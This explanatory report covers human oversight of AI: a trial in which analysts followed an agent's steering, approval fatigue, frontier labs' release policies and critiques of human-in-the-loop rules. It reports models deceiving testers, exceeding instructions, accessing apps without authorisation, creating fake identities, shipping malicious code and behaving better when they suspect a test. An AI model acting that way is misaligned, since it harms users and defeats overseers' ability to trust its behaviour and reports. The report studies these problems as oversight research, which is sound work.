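The better criticism is that many analysts didn't treat the judgement calls as choices. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that in 39% of them, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent expert might choose the other option. Whether a cooperative should care about yield per hectare or yield relative to costs depends on what its members want, so the board would presumably have wanted to know that the choice could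 determine the service's future. An analyst could have shown this by running the analysis both ways. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, a response to the trial, the data scientist Turner (2026) likewise says that before signing an analysis, he wants to be able to explain how its conclusions would change under the alternatives.

Taking the agent away might have made the analyses worse. Another 11 analysts did the task without AI, and graders who didn't know who had used the agent found serious errors of method or code in six of their analyses, compared with three of the 50 produced with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in errors, but the researchers don't seem to have assigned the 11 at random. According to ifeng, the 11 chose to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or motivation.

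The trial probably overstates how much an ordinary agent would sway people, because the researchers told this one to pick a side and argue for it. The trial also used only one task, with synthetic data, and nobody's farm or career depended on the answer. Analysts who know their field or must defend their choices to a real board might resist more.

Experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI didn't reliably reduce the agent's influence in the trial, according to ifeng's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). But a sample of 50 could easily miss a moderate difference, and nearly a third of the participants had worked in analysis for two years or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started, which is a reason for caution about the borderline results but could hardly have produced an effect of 72 points.

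### When every team asks the same model

The coin flips spread the agent's influence in both directions, so it largely cancelled out across all the analysts, but it wouldn't cancel out in ordinary use. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it any preferences, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If it had chosen at random between two options each time, any particular combination would have come up in about 3% of runs.

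If five teams separately consulted this agent about the same analytical decision, and each followed the agent's default 86% of the time, all five would reach the same answer about 47% of the time. If they instead chose independently between two equally attractive options, all five would agree only about 6% of the time. The 47% figure assumes that a default sways people as much as a preference the agent was instructed to defend, so the real effect is probably smaller.

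A board that sees five matching reports will reasonably assume the answer is reliable. Herdağdelen and colleagues, quoted by Wright, warn that "Apparent consensus may then reflect the model's priors rather than independent judgment". (A model's priors are its existing assumptions and leanings.) Canada requires at least two peer reviewers for its highest-impact systems, but two reviewers who consult the same model may provide little more scrutiny than one. The researchers are particularly concerned about AI safety research, where people already use AI agents to examine other AI systems, so a model's bias could affect the work meant to detect it.

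They suggest that agents give the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before offering their own. Agents could also point out when a decision has more than one reasonable answer. Organisations should choose which decisions need a person's independent judgement and set aside time for it, because a signature on a recommendation is becoming weaker evidence that the signer reached it alone.

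The trial didn't test any of these remedies. Asking for users' views first seems unlikely to do much to preserve those views, because analysts often abandoned positions they had already stated, and cognitive forcing did little for the doctors in the heart-sound study. Asking first would at least leave a record of what people thought before they heard from the agent. An agent that argues both sides seems more promising, since the analysts heard a case for only one side.

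Planted errors, which work well for airport screeners, can't detect this kind of deference because neither option is wrong. An organisation could instead run a training exercise in which a coin flip, as in the trial, decides which option the agent argues for with each employee. It could then check whether employees tend to choose that option, and tell them about the test afterwards.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

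The analysts spent about an hour with the agent, so the trial can't show what happens to people who supervise agents for months. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that such people lose the abilities they need for the job, or "oversight degrades the overseer". The idea goes back to an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is when it fails.

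Mitchell and colleagues think that AI agents make this worse. The person who supervises an agent is usually the one who gave it the task, and she wants it finished. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than she can read them, and it keeps stopping to ask for permission. After enough requests, she approves them without paying much attention, which researchers call approval fatigue. She also does less of the work herself, so she gradually loses the knowledge she needs to recognise a bad step.

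Training could then reinforce the problem. If developers treat a user's approval as a sign of success, a tired user's quick "yes" counts as much as a careful one. Even if no developer intends this, the agent may learn to write confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which make careless approval more likely.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers reserve approval requests for steps that need human judgement and group related actions into a single review. They advise employers to schedule breaks, rotate staff, have them regularly do the task without AI and stop rewarding sheer output. Employers could also track whether reviewers spend less time per decision while approving just as much. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could misuse the data.

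One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. This shows that supervising an agent is harder, but not that people get worse at it with time. Their evidence for a lasting loss of skill comes largely from other kinds of automation, self-reports and early research on brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. The argument about fatigue and volume is better supported.

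Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that better-aligned agents will need less supervision. They argue that developers often align models using people's ratings, and people tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when these make them less sceptical. An agent could therefore get better at winning approval without getting safer. They conclude that developers should check approvals against an independent measure of how carefully people reviewed the work.

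### What people do with the approve button

Records of real use support parts of this argument, though they are hard to interpret. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic analysis of millions of interactions with agents, nearly half of them in software engineering. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions per session fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, according to a summary of the analysis on jc-aiwiki. Over the same months, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

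Mitchell and colleagues would treat a falling rate of disagreement as a possible sign of fatigue, but the agent may also have improved. As with any low override rate, Anthropic can't tell which explanation is right without knowing how many of the agent's mistakes its staff let through.

According to the same summary, Claude Code pauses for clarification on complex tasks more than twice as often as people interrupt it. These pauses are a useful safeguard when the agent detects its own uncertainty. But they also leave the agent largely in control of when a person gets involved, so the person may never hear about a choice that the agent treats as obvious.

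It is no longer realistic for people to read everything their AI agents produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read all their agents' output. Many now build tools to monitor the agents instead.

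Anthropic thinks a supervisor doesn't have to approve every action as long as she can intervene when it matters. The usage data partly support this view. A human is in the loop for 73% of the actions that agents take through the company's public interface for developers, but only 0.8% of actions are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Someone who approved every action would approve about 124 reversible actions for each irreversible one. Asking her less often, and mainly about the risky steps, should leave her more attention for them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend something similar.

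The difficulty is deciding which steps matter. Anthropic found that in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people decided what to build and the agent decided how to build it. *An Introduction to Agent Engineering* (Hamamoto, 2026) puts the split at about 70% of planning decisions for people and 80% of execution decisions for the AI. But choosing a statistical method or a way to weight farms can easily be mistaken for execution. An agent that asks for approval only before irreversible actions, such as deleting a file or sending an email, would make both choices without asking.

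## How frontier AI companies decide whether safeguards are sufficient

The companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, mostly decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a policy on how they test for dangerous abilities and who approves the safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, finds that such policies generally include plans for internal and external oversight. The people who apply these policies are fully in command, because they can refuse to release a model, but they work for the company that wants to sell it.

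### OpenAI's approval chain

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up its own improvement. A model has *High* capability if it would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and *Critical* capability if it would create a new kind of threat. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development.

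The decision then goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a panel appointed by OpenAI's leadership, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper testing first, including by outside experts.
3. Staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well they work and the residual risk.
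4. The SAG recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and suggests better ones or a more limited release.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk.
6. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The SAG has no veto. Leadership can decide without it, and the framework expressly says that the SAG can't "filibuster". Its members serve one-year terms that leadership may renew, and their recommendations are supposed to be as "non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. These limits put the SAG on the placation rung of Arnstein's ladder.

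But the SAG is better placed than Ofqual's advisory group was. It sees the test results before the decision, and OpenAI has to document its reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the results and the SAG's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive material. A chief executive who overruled the SAG would therefore leave a record that colleagues could find.

In Baum and Laux's terms, the chief executive is a gate and the board has a switch. The switch is useful only if directors learn about a bad decision in time, and they get most of their information from management.

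The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but gives no figure for "sufficiently". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026 meant to satisfy Californian and EU law, is more specific about harm. It covers, among other things, the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. These figures do not set a limit on how likely such an incident may be before OpenAI must hold the model back.

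The newer document requires OpenAI to write down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. This is a good rule because it gives a later reviewer something definite to check. OpenAI also says it has treated some models as having crossed a threshold when its tests couldn't rule that out.

The Preparedness Framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the competitor's. The argument for this is that withholding a capability does less good once people can get it elsewhere. The drawback is that a careless competitor then affects which safeguards OpenAI considers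 sufficient.

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that none of its models had Critical capability and that it expected to update the framework before any did. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. The following month OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and it says in its safety overview that the model meets the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities.

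Accounts also differ on who prepares the evidence. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025, staff documented a model's capabilities and safeguards and sought comments from inside and outside the company. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided together whether the safeguards were sufficient, and informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to choose the directors. A third version, published in February 2026, introduced regular risk reports and provides for outside reviews of them in some circumstances.

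Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 uses a *safety case*, a structured argument that a model's risks are acceptably low. If a model reaches one of the framework's capability levels, it can be generally released only after the "appropriate governance function" finds the safety case adequate. An earlier version from February 2025 named three internal Google councils as examples of who might review the response to a dangerous capability. Outsiders therefore have more difficulty telling who is responsible at Google DeepMind than at OpenAI or Anthropic, where the policy points to a particular job.

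At all three companies, then, the final decision is internal.

### OpenAI refuses its own model

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was meant to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. After The Wall Street Journal broke the story, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model.

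OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra had done badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions to finish a task, as summarised by Jackson (2026) in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, a commentary for the AI policy publication Transformer. Jain said that it "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted by Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press report. The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour.

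These results matter because the Preparedness Framework treats a model's good behaviour as a possible safeguard. OpenAI can argue that a model won't cause severe harm by itself because it shows very little deception, or because it reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm. GPT-6.1 Astra's results weakened both arguments. OpenAI could still have tried to rely on the framework's other options, such as closer monitoring or restricting what the model can access. However, in its account of the work leading up to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had described detection and containment as a second layer of defence on top of a very high standard of alignment.

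Beaumont reports that the concerns came from OpenAI's researchers. Jain publicly explained the outcome, but under the framework the decision was up to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he had designated.

OpenAI had set a release date but did not go ahead with the release after the tests went badly. This is good evidence that an internal review can change an outcome.

The refusal also did OpenAI some harm, though nobody has published an estimate of how much. OpenAI had to drop the model a day before DevDay, its conference for software developers, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson expects some people to call the announcement a publicity stunt, but he responds that many people who work on AI sincerely believe it is dangerous, and that investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

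Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra could have cost OpenAI much more. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so it still had a new and very capable model to sell. It also planned to build later versions on GPT-6.1 Astra's underlying model, so the return on its investment was delayed rather than lost. The decision came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the industry was under pressure over safety. A company that had fallen behind its competitors, with no recent release and less public attention, would find it harder to withhold a model.

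On the day of the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published its results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. In simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. It invented identities to deceive software developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. OpenAI's reviewers could evidently refuse a model, but they had approved this one, which had some of the same faults as the one they refused.

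### What changed before GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which reports the model's tests and safeguards, is dated 17 November, 50 days after the company confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The next day, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, in which it describes its safeguards from training to release and says that stricter requirements are slowing releases.

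OpenAI's safeguards cover three stages: research, internal use and release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's post, describes some of them. OpenAI trains models in environments without internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the system stops the work automatically. Staff can also order a research process to stop, and it must then stop producing output within 35 seconds.

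Some of this predates GPT-6.1 Astra. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models were involved in a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring. By August, the new monitoring was adding about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had already introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before employees can use it.

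OpenAI clearly spent more on safeguards during 2026, but it's harder to identify which changes it made because of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the refusal, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework for them. If it adopts the idea, reviewers could object well before the release decision.

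Better safeguards around a model don't prove that the model itself behaves better. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the released GPT-6.2 Astra "seems pretty misaligned to me". He complained that it takes on more than the user asked for and works towards whatever an AI grader would reward. This is one user's judgement, partly based on other users' feedback, and carries less weight than systematic tests. But it concerns a fault similar to one that prevented the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the model improved or just met the standard for release.

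### A judgement based on 16 employees

OpenAI's reviewers had clear test results, but Anthropic had much less evidence in February 2026, when it had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest model, could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. A model that could do this might speed up AI development enough to require stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's model already scored so highly on most of the automated tests that the tests could no longer rule out its being able to replace a researcher. The judgement in Anthropic's risk report therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to the model's system card, none of them thought that three months of work on its tools and supporting software could make it a drop-in replacement.

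It was reasonable to ask people who use a model every day, because they know things about it that tests miss, but too much depended on their answers. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers would have said yes, a random sample of 16 would still contain no yes nearly one time in five. The respondents also shared an employer and had a financial interest in its success, which could matter even if they all answered honestly, as Meyer and Rowan's account of good faith in organisations suggests. If they had also used Claude to think through the question, their answers would have been even less independent, because the analysts in Anthropic's own trial readily adopted an agent's views.

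METR reviewed this section of the report from outside. This adds a check to a decision otherwise made among colleagues, because an outside reviewer can challenge the survey's wording, its sample and the conclusion the company drew from it. But a review can't turn 16 opinions into a measurement. For that, Anthropic would need harder tests, or records of how much research the model completes without help.

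OpenAI's evidence gave it a reason to stop, while Anthropic used the survey as a reason to carry on without the stronger safeguards. Weak evidence is more worrying when it is used to justify carrying on, because a mistake then leaves people exposed to the risk.

### Models that suspect a test

Better tests may not be enough, because a model can behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. The AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

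Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tasks when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluations, evaluators will measure a rate of about 1.4%. If it suspects a test in only 20% of real tasks, the rate in use will be 8.2%, about six times higher. These rates are invented, and a model might behave the same whether or not it suspects a test. But reviewers deciding whether to approve a release can't tell from the 1.4% alone whether it does.

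The possibility that a model noticed it was being tested casts more doubt on good results than on bad ones, because the model may have behaved well in response to the test. If it deceives its testers even though it may have noticed, they have more reason for concern. The case for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore stronger than the case for releasing a model that passed the same tests.

One objection to this is that a model might attack a simulated target because it has worked out that nobody can get hurt, as a person might in a video game. GPT-6 Astra often appeared to know that it was in a simulation during the AISI's tests. Robert Kirk, who leads the AISI's alignment testing, replied that the behaviour was still concerning because the model's reasoning was uncertain, and it also attacked targets it had described as real.

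OpenAI's frameworks treat the abilities a model shows in a test as a lower bound on what it can do, since users may find ways to get more out of it. Bad behaviour needs the same caution, because a reviewer who takes a low rate of deception in tests as the true rate may underestimate how often the model deceives.

### What outsiders can check

The company decides how much of a role outsiders have. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI "may" ask external experts and other stakeholders whether its safeguards are sufficient. The Preparedness Framework provides for independent testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. The testers' findings are part of the evidence that goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), but the testers have no vote.

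Even a willing and expert tester can run out of time or access. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had a problem with its protections against misuse for cyberattacks before its release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its own external testing campaigns confirmed that the final version blocked all the serious attacks they had verified. The AISI had examined the safeguards, but it couldn't properly test whether the final version that users would get worked.

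Governments can exert more pressure when they choose to. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and have access approved customer by customer. This safeguard was chosen partly from outside the company, although it was a request about one model.

Jackson thinks this is far too little. He approves of the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that OpenAI shouldn't have been the one to make it, because companies profit from having the best model and competitors may exploit any delay. He also points out that OpenAI's agents accessed Australian government medical data and that the company apparently took weeks to tell officials. On the other hand, OpenAI's staff knew the model best and did stop it, and the GPT-5.5 case suggests that a government tester may not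 yet get what it needs. But that is partly a reason to give testers better access, which the company controls.

An approval body also can't review a release it doesn't know about. In 2022 Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve important releases of OpenAI's technology. In June 2024 Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but after the article appeared it acknowledged that Bing had run small tests with an early version of the model that the board hadn't reviewed.

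The board had the formal authority and may have been able to judge the model, but Microsoft could release the software to users without the board's approval. OpenAI's newer rule that a model must pass an evaluation before internal use is stronger if computer systems enforce it, because employees who forget to ask then can't start using the model.

### What part the public has

People outside the companies mostly learn about these decisions afterwards. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons when it makes a major release, though it may redact or summarise them. The promise doesn't clearly cover models that OpenAI decides not to release. The public first heard about GPT-6.1 Astra from a newspaper. This makes the review process harder to judge, because refusals and near-refusals are the best evidence of whether it works.

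Companies have consulted the public on questions other than whether safeguards are sufficient. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI system. The researchers trained an experimental model on the resulting principles. The exercise also had a small effect on a product, because Anthropic later added one of the principles, on respect for disability rights, to the rules it used to train its Claude 3 models.

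OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In 2025 it asked roughly 1,000 people in several countries to judge how models should respond to difficult requests, compared their views with its Model Spec (the document that describes how its models should behave), and changed parts of the Spec.

These exercises concerned what a model should say, whom it should respect and which requests it should refuse. That relates loosely to safeguards, since a refusal is a safeguard. But the participants didn't see a Safeguards Report, and the companies didn't ask them how much residual risk was acceptable or whether a particular model should be released. Their position was much like that of Amsterdam's Participation Council when the city accepted its advice on the model's inputs, except that the companies hadn't shown them a system they could ask to have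 stopped.

There are reasons to keep some of this work among specialists. A full account of how a model could help someone build a biological weapon would be dangerous to publish, and 1,000 volunteers can't assess a defence against hackers. Neither reason applies to deciding what chance of 50 deaths is worth accepting for a better product. Specialists can estimate that chance, but they have no special authority to accept the risk on behalf of the people who might die. The EU's legal duties to consult affected people are weak, and OpenAI's frameworks add only that the company may ask "other stakeholders" for their views.

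## The case against relying on human oversight, and proposals to repair it

Governments keep requiring human oversight of AI, although much of the research on it is discouraging. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 of these policies and argues that governments shouldn't use oversight as their main safeguard. His reasoning goes like this:

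1. The policies count on people to notice when an algorithm is wrong or biased, and to correct it.
2. Research shows that people mostly can't. They accept bad advice, reject good advice and misjudge how accurate the algorithm is.
3. The policies therefore create a false sense of security, which helps agencies to adopt flawed or controversial systems.
4. When one of these systems does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who should have prevented it.

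Green discusses two American cases in which officials cited human judgement as a reason to allow a tool or not to blame it. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let a judge consider a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing Eric Loomis. The company kept its method secret, but the court trusted judges to use the score with discretion and required a written warning about its limits. In 2020 police in Detroit wrongly arrested Robert Williams after face recognition software matched him to a shoplifter, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work.

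People aren't always as bad at oversight as Green suggests. Allegheny's call screeners caught some of their tool's worst scores, and the law students who checked court files caught most of their AI assistant's mistakes. But those reviewers had time and could check the original records. A law that requires a human reviewer in every agency doesn't guarantee either, so Green's objection to the policies still holds.

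Doctors often lack the time too. Abulibdeh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, calls human review in health care more symbolic reassurance than protection. Clinicians work under constraints that stop them from properly questioning an AI's output, and a single reviewer can easily miss harm to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once.

Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, goes further and argues that people who know their own limits should commit in advance to following the AI, because they tend to mistake hard cases for easy ones and so ignore its advice just when it would help them most. This commitment is reasonable when the system works, but in the heart-sound experiment, doctors who had made it would have got every case wrong once the system failed.

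### Who absorbs the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who is blamed when a system they had little control over fails. This protects the technology at the expense of the human closest to it.

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The operators had made things worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the core, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank, which misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe and chosen not to shut down the reactor.

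The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 was similar. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers in highly automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. At the steepest angles the stall warning stopped because the computer treated the readings as invalid, and it sounded again whenever a pilot began to lower the nose. All 228 people on board died. Airbus had already started to replace that type of sensor, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

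The autopilot had met its certification standard, which required it to give the crew a set amount of time to take over, so formally only the crew had failed. An AI provider that had supplied a stop button and a warning about automation bias could try the same defence.

The third accident Elish discusses involved a reviewer whose whole job was oversight. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel. Uber's software had misclassified the pedestrian and disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, add that the driver received her first warning 0.2 seconds before the impact, and that she bore all the criminal liability. She bore some blame, since she had allegedly been watching her phone, but Uber had asked her to watch for 19 minutes with nothing to do and had far more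 control over the car's behaviour than she did.

Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press and the lawsuits focused on the machine. The technicians could not have known it had malfunctioned, and by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had pointed to the manufacturer. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, well-publicised accidents. A lender's skewed rejection rate would also emerge slowly, which might protect its reviewer, though her name would be on every letter.

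### Proof before adoption

Green would reverse the burden of proof. Usually an agency puts its system into use first, and critics then have to show that a reviewer is failing. Under his proposal, the agency would first write a report that justifies using an algorithm for the decision at all and gives evidence that the proposed oversight works. If no such evidence exists, it would run experiments in which people make decisions with the algorithm. It would publish the report, reply to public comments and obtain democratic approval before adopting the system.

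Some systems should be rejected before anyone tests how well people can review their output. Officials use their judgement partly to give people individual justice and due process, so an algorithm that scores people by general patterns may not suit a decision that depends on one person's circumstances.

In Amsterdam, this procedure would have given elected councillors a vote before the city piloted its welfare fraud model, and would have required the city to answer the Participation Council's objections. The tests might have been less useful, because the reweighted model looked fair to migrants on old applications, but its bias changed direction when the city used it on new ones.

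Reviewers can change as well. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports that people in his experiments grew more dependent over time on systems that gave them direct answers. When such a system later went wrong, they missed even obvious errors. A test before adoption would measure reviewers before this dependence develops, so Spatola wants agencies to check whether people still notice failures after long exposure. He warns that oversight becomes "procedural theater" without working conditions that allow real scrutiny.

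The proposal is also biased towards the status quo. An agency would have to prove that the algorithm and its reviewer work, but not that its existing officials do. Amsterdam's caseworkers had biases of their own. Putting both arrangements through the same test would be fairer.

### Institutions that expect overseers to fail

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, agrees with Green that the remedy lies in the design of institutions, but he concentrates on making oversight more reliable. Democracies hold elections and let courts overrule ministers because they assume that people in power may be incompetent or self-serving. These checks give citizens a good reason to trust their government. Laux applies the same thinking to overseers, who may lack the skill for the job or have the wrong incentives, and proposes six principles, mainly for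 public bodies:

| Principle | How it would work | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | An agency shows with evidence that its overseers are competent | People agree on what counts as an injury, but not on what counts as a fair decision |
| Periodical mandates | Auditors rotate, so they needn't please one client to keep its business | New auditors have less experience |
| Collective decisions | Several people decide, so one careless or corrupt member matters less | Groups can become polarised or amplify their members' errors |
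| Limited powers | Oversight bodies with similar expertise check one another | Moving power away from the most expert body is hard to justify |
| Legal accountability | People can complain, appeal or sue when oversight fails | They need to know how the oversight worked |
| Transparency | The agency discloses whether a person was really involved, whether she used AI herself, and how reviewers did in tests | Ordinary citizens have to be able to understand it |

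Laux expects all six principles to improve incentives, but he is less sure about their effect on skill. Rotation could reduce skill, so he would combine it with a minimum level of competence. He also has doubts about the AI Act's rule that two people must confirm a biometric match. A second person makes corruption harder, but two people are almost always too few to gain much from pooling their judgement, so he would add a third if the aim were better decisions.

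His most delicate suggestion is to let people sue overseers who fail intentionally or through negligence, as they can already sue doctors. But a doctor usually has some say in how she examines a patient. If the lender's reviewer has ninety seconds for each file, a lawsuit would blame her for failures she had little control over, which is the problem Elish describes. Liability for overseers makes sense only if the employer is also liable for the conditions it sets.

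### The people around the reviewer

Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that laws such as the AI Act focus too much on one person and one machine. She draws on research in fields such as radiology, policing and law that found professionals develop expertise through their dealings with other people. If so, the quality of oversight depends on how reviewers interact with each other, the system's developers and the people affected by their decisions.

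Reviewers who get a confident score or a fluent answer may stop asking their colleagues for advice. Banks cites a study in which leading language models endorsed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did so. She argues that reviewers may become less willing to hear criticism over time, and wants them to maintain relationships with colleagues, especially when they disagree. Developers should study how reviewers work, and reviewers can help to choose data and monitor the model.

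Banks offers a theory and doesn't measure how much oversight improves when these relationships do, but some of the evidence fits it. Staff in Colorado reviewed child protection reports in teams, and Allegheny's supervisors talked over difficult cases across their desks. The Uber risk team that deactivated drivers' accounts never spoke to the drivers. Leiden University (2026), presenting a chapter on the AI Act by the legal scholar Melanie Fink, also lists the overseer's environment as a marker of effective oversight, along with their authority and understanding of the system.

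The theory has the advantage of making it harder to blame a single reviewer for everything, but an inspector would have trouble deciding whether a team's relationships are good enough. She could at least check whether reviewers have time to consult each other and whether developers respond to the faults reviewers report.

### Reasons other than accuracy

A reviewer may be worth having even if she doesn't make decisions more accurate. Laux notes that people also defend oversight because it promotes legitimacy, accountability, dignity and human autonomy. A person who loses her benefits may reasonably feel that someone should have considered her case as an individual. In a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), Ali Shah of the consultancy Accenture says that businesses also want confidence in AI, which has to involve people judging whether it works as intended.

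Others care most about the chance to object. *Dis/ordering AI–Human Oversight*, a 2026 article on the AI Act, suggests that oversight can be a form of contestation instead of mere supervision. A good reviewer would then need to hear the applicant's side and be able to reopen the case, and the number of errors she spotted unaided would matter less.

None of these reasons supports having a ceremonial reviewer. If she hasn't read the file, nobody has considered the applicant as an individual, and nobody can honestly answer for the decision.

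Giving every applicant a real review can also lead to more wrong decisions, if the lender's reviewer adds more errors than she corrects. The lender could instead let the model decide and have people hear appeals, which would add no errors in cases where nobody appeals. But this only helps applicants who know how to appeal and have the energy to do it.

### How much can the person's answer change?

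Chiodo and colleagues classify human involvement by what the person's answers can affect. They borrow the *oracle machine* from computability theory, the study of what computers can and can't calculate. An oracle machine is an imaginary computer that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer, and they treat the person as that source.

A question counts as a *real query* only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results. Pressing an emergency stop doesn't count, because it just ends the process without a result. This gives three set-ups:

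| Set-up | In computability theory | Planning a car journey | Deciding on a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | A total function: the machine alone determines the result | The driver accepts or rejects one route | An employee releases or blocks the model's decision |
| Endpoint action | A many-one reduction: one real query at the end, and the answer is the result | The driver picks one of several routes | An employee sees a score and makes the decision |
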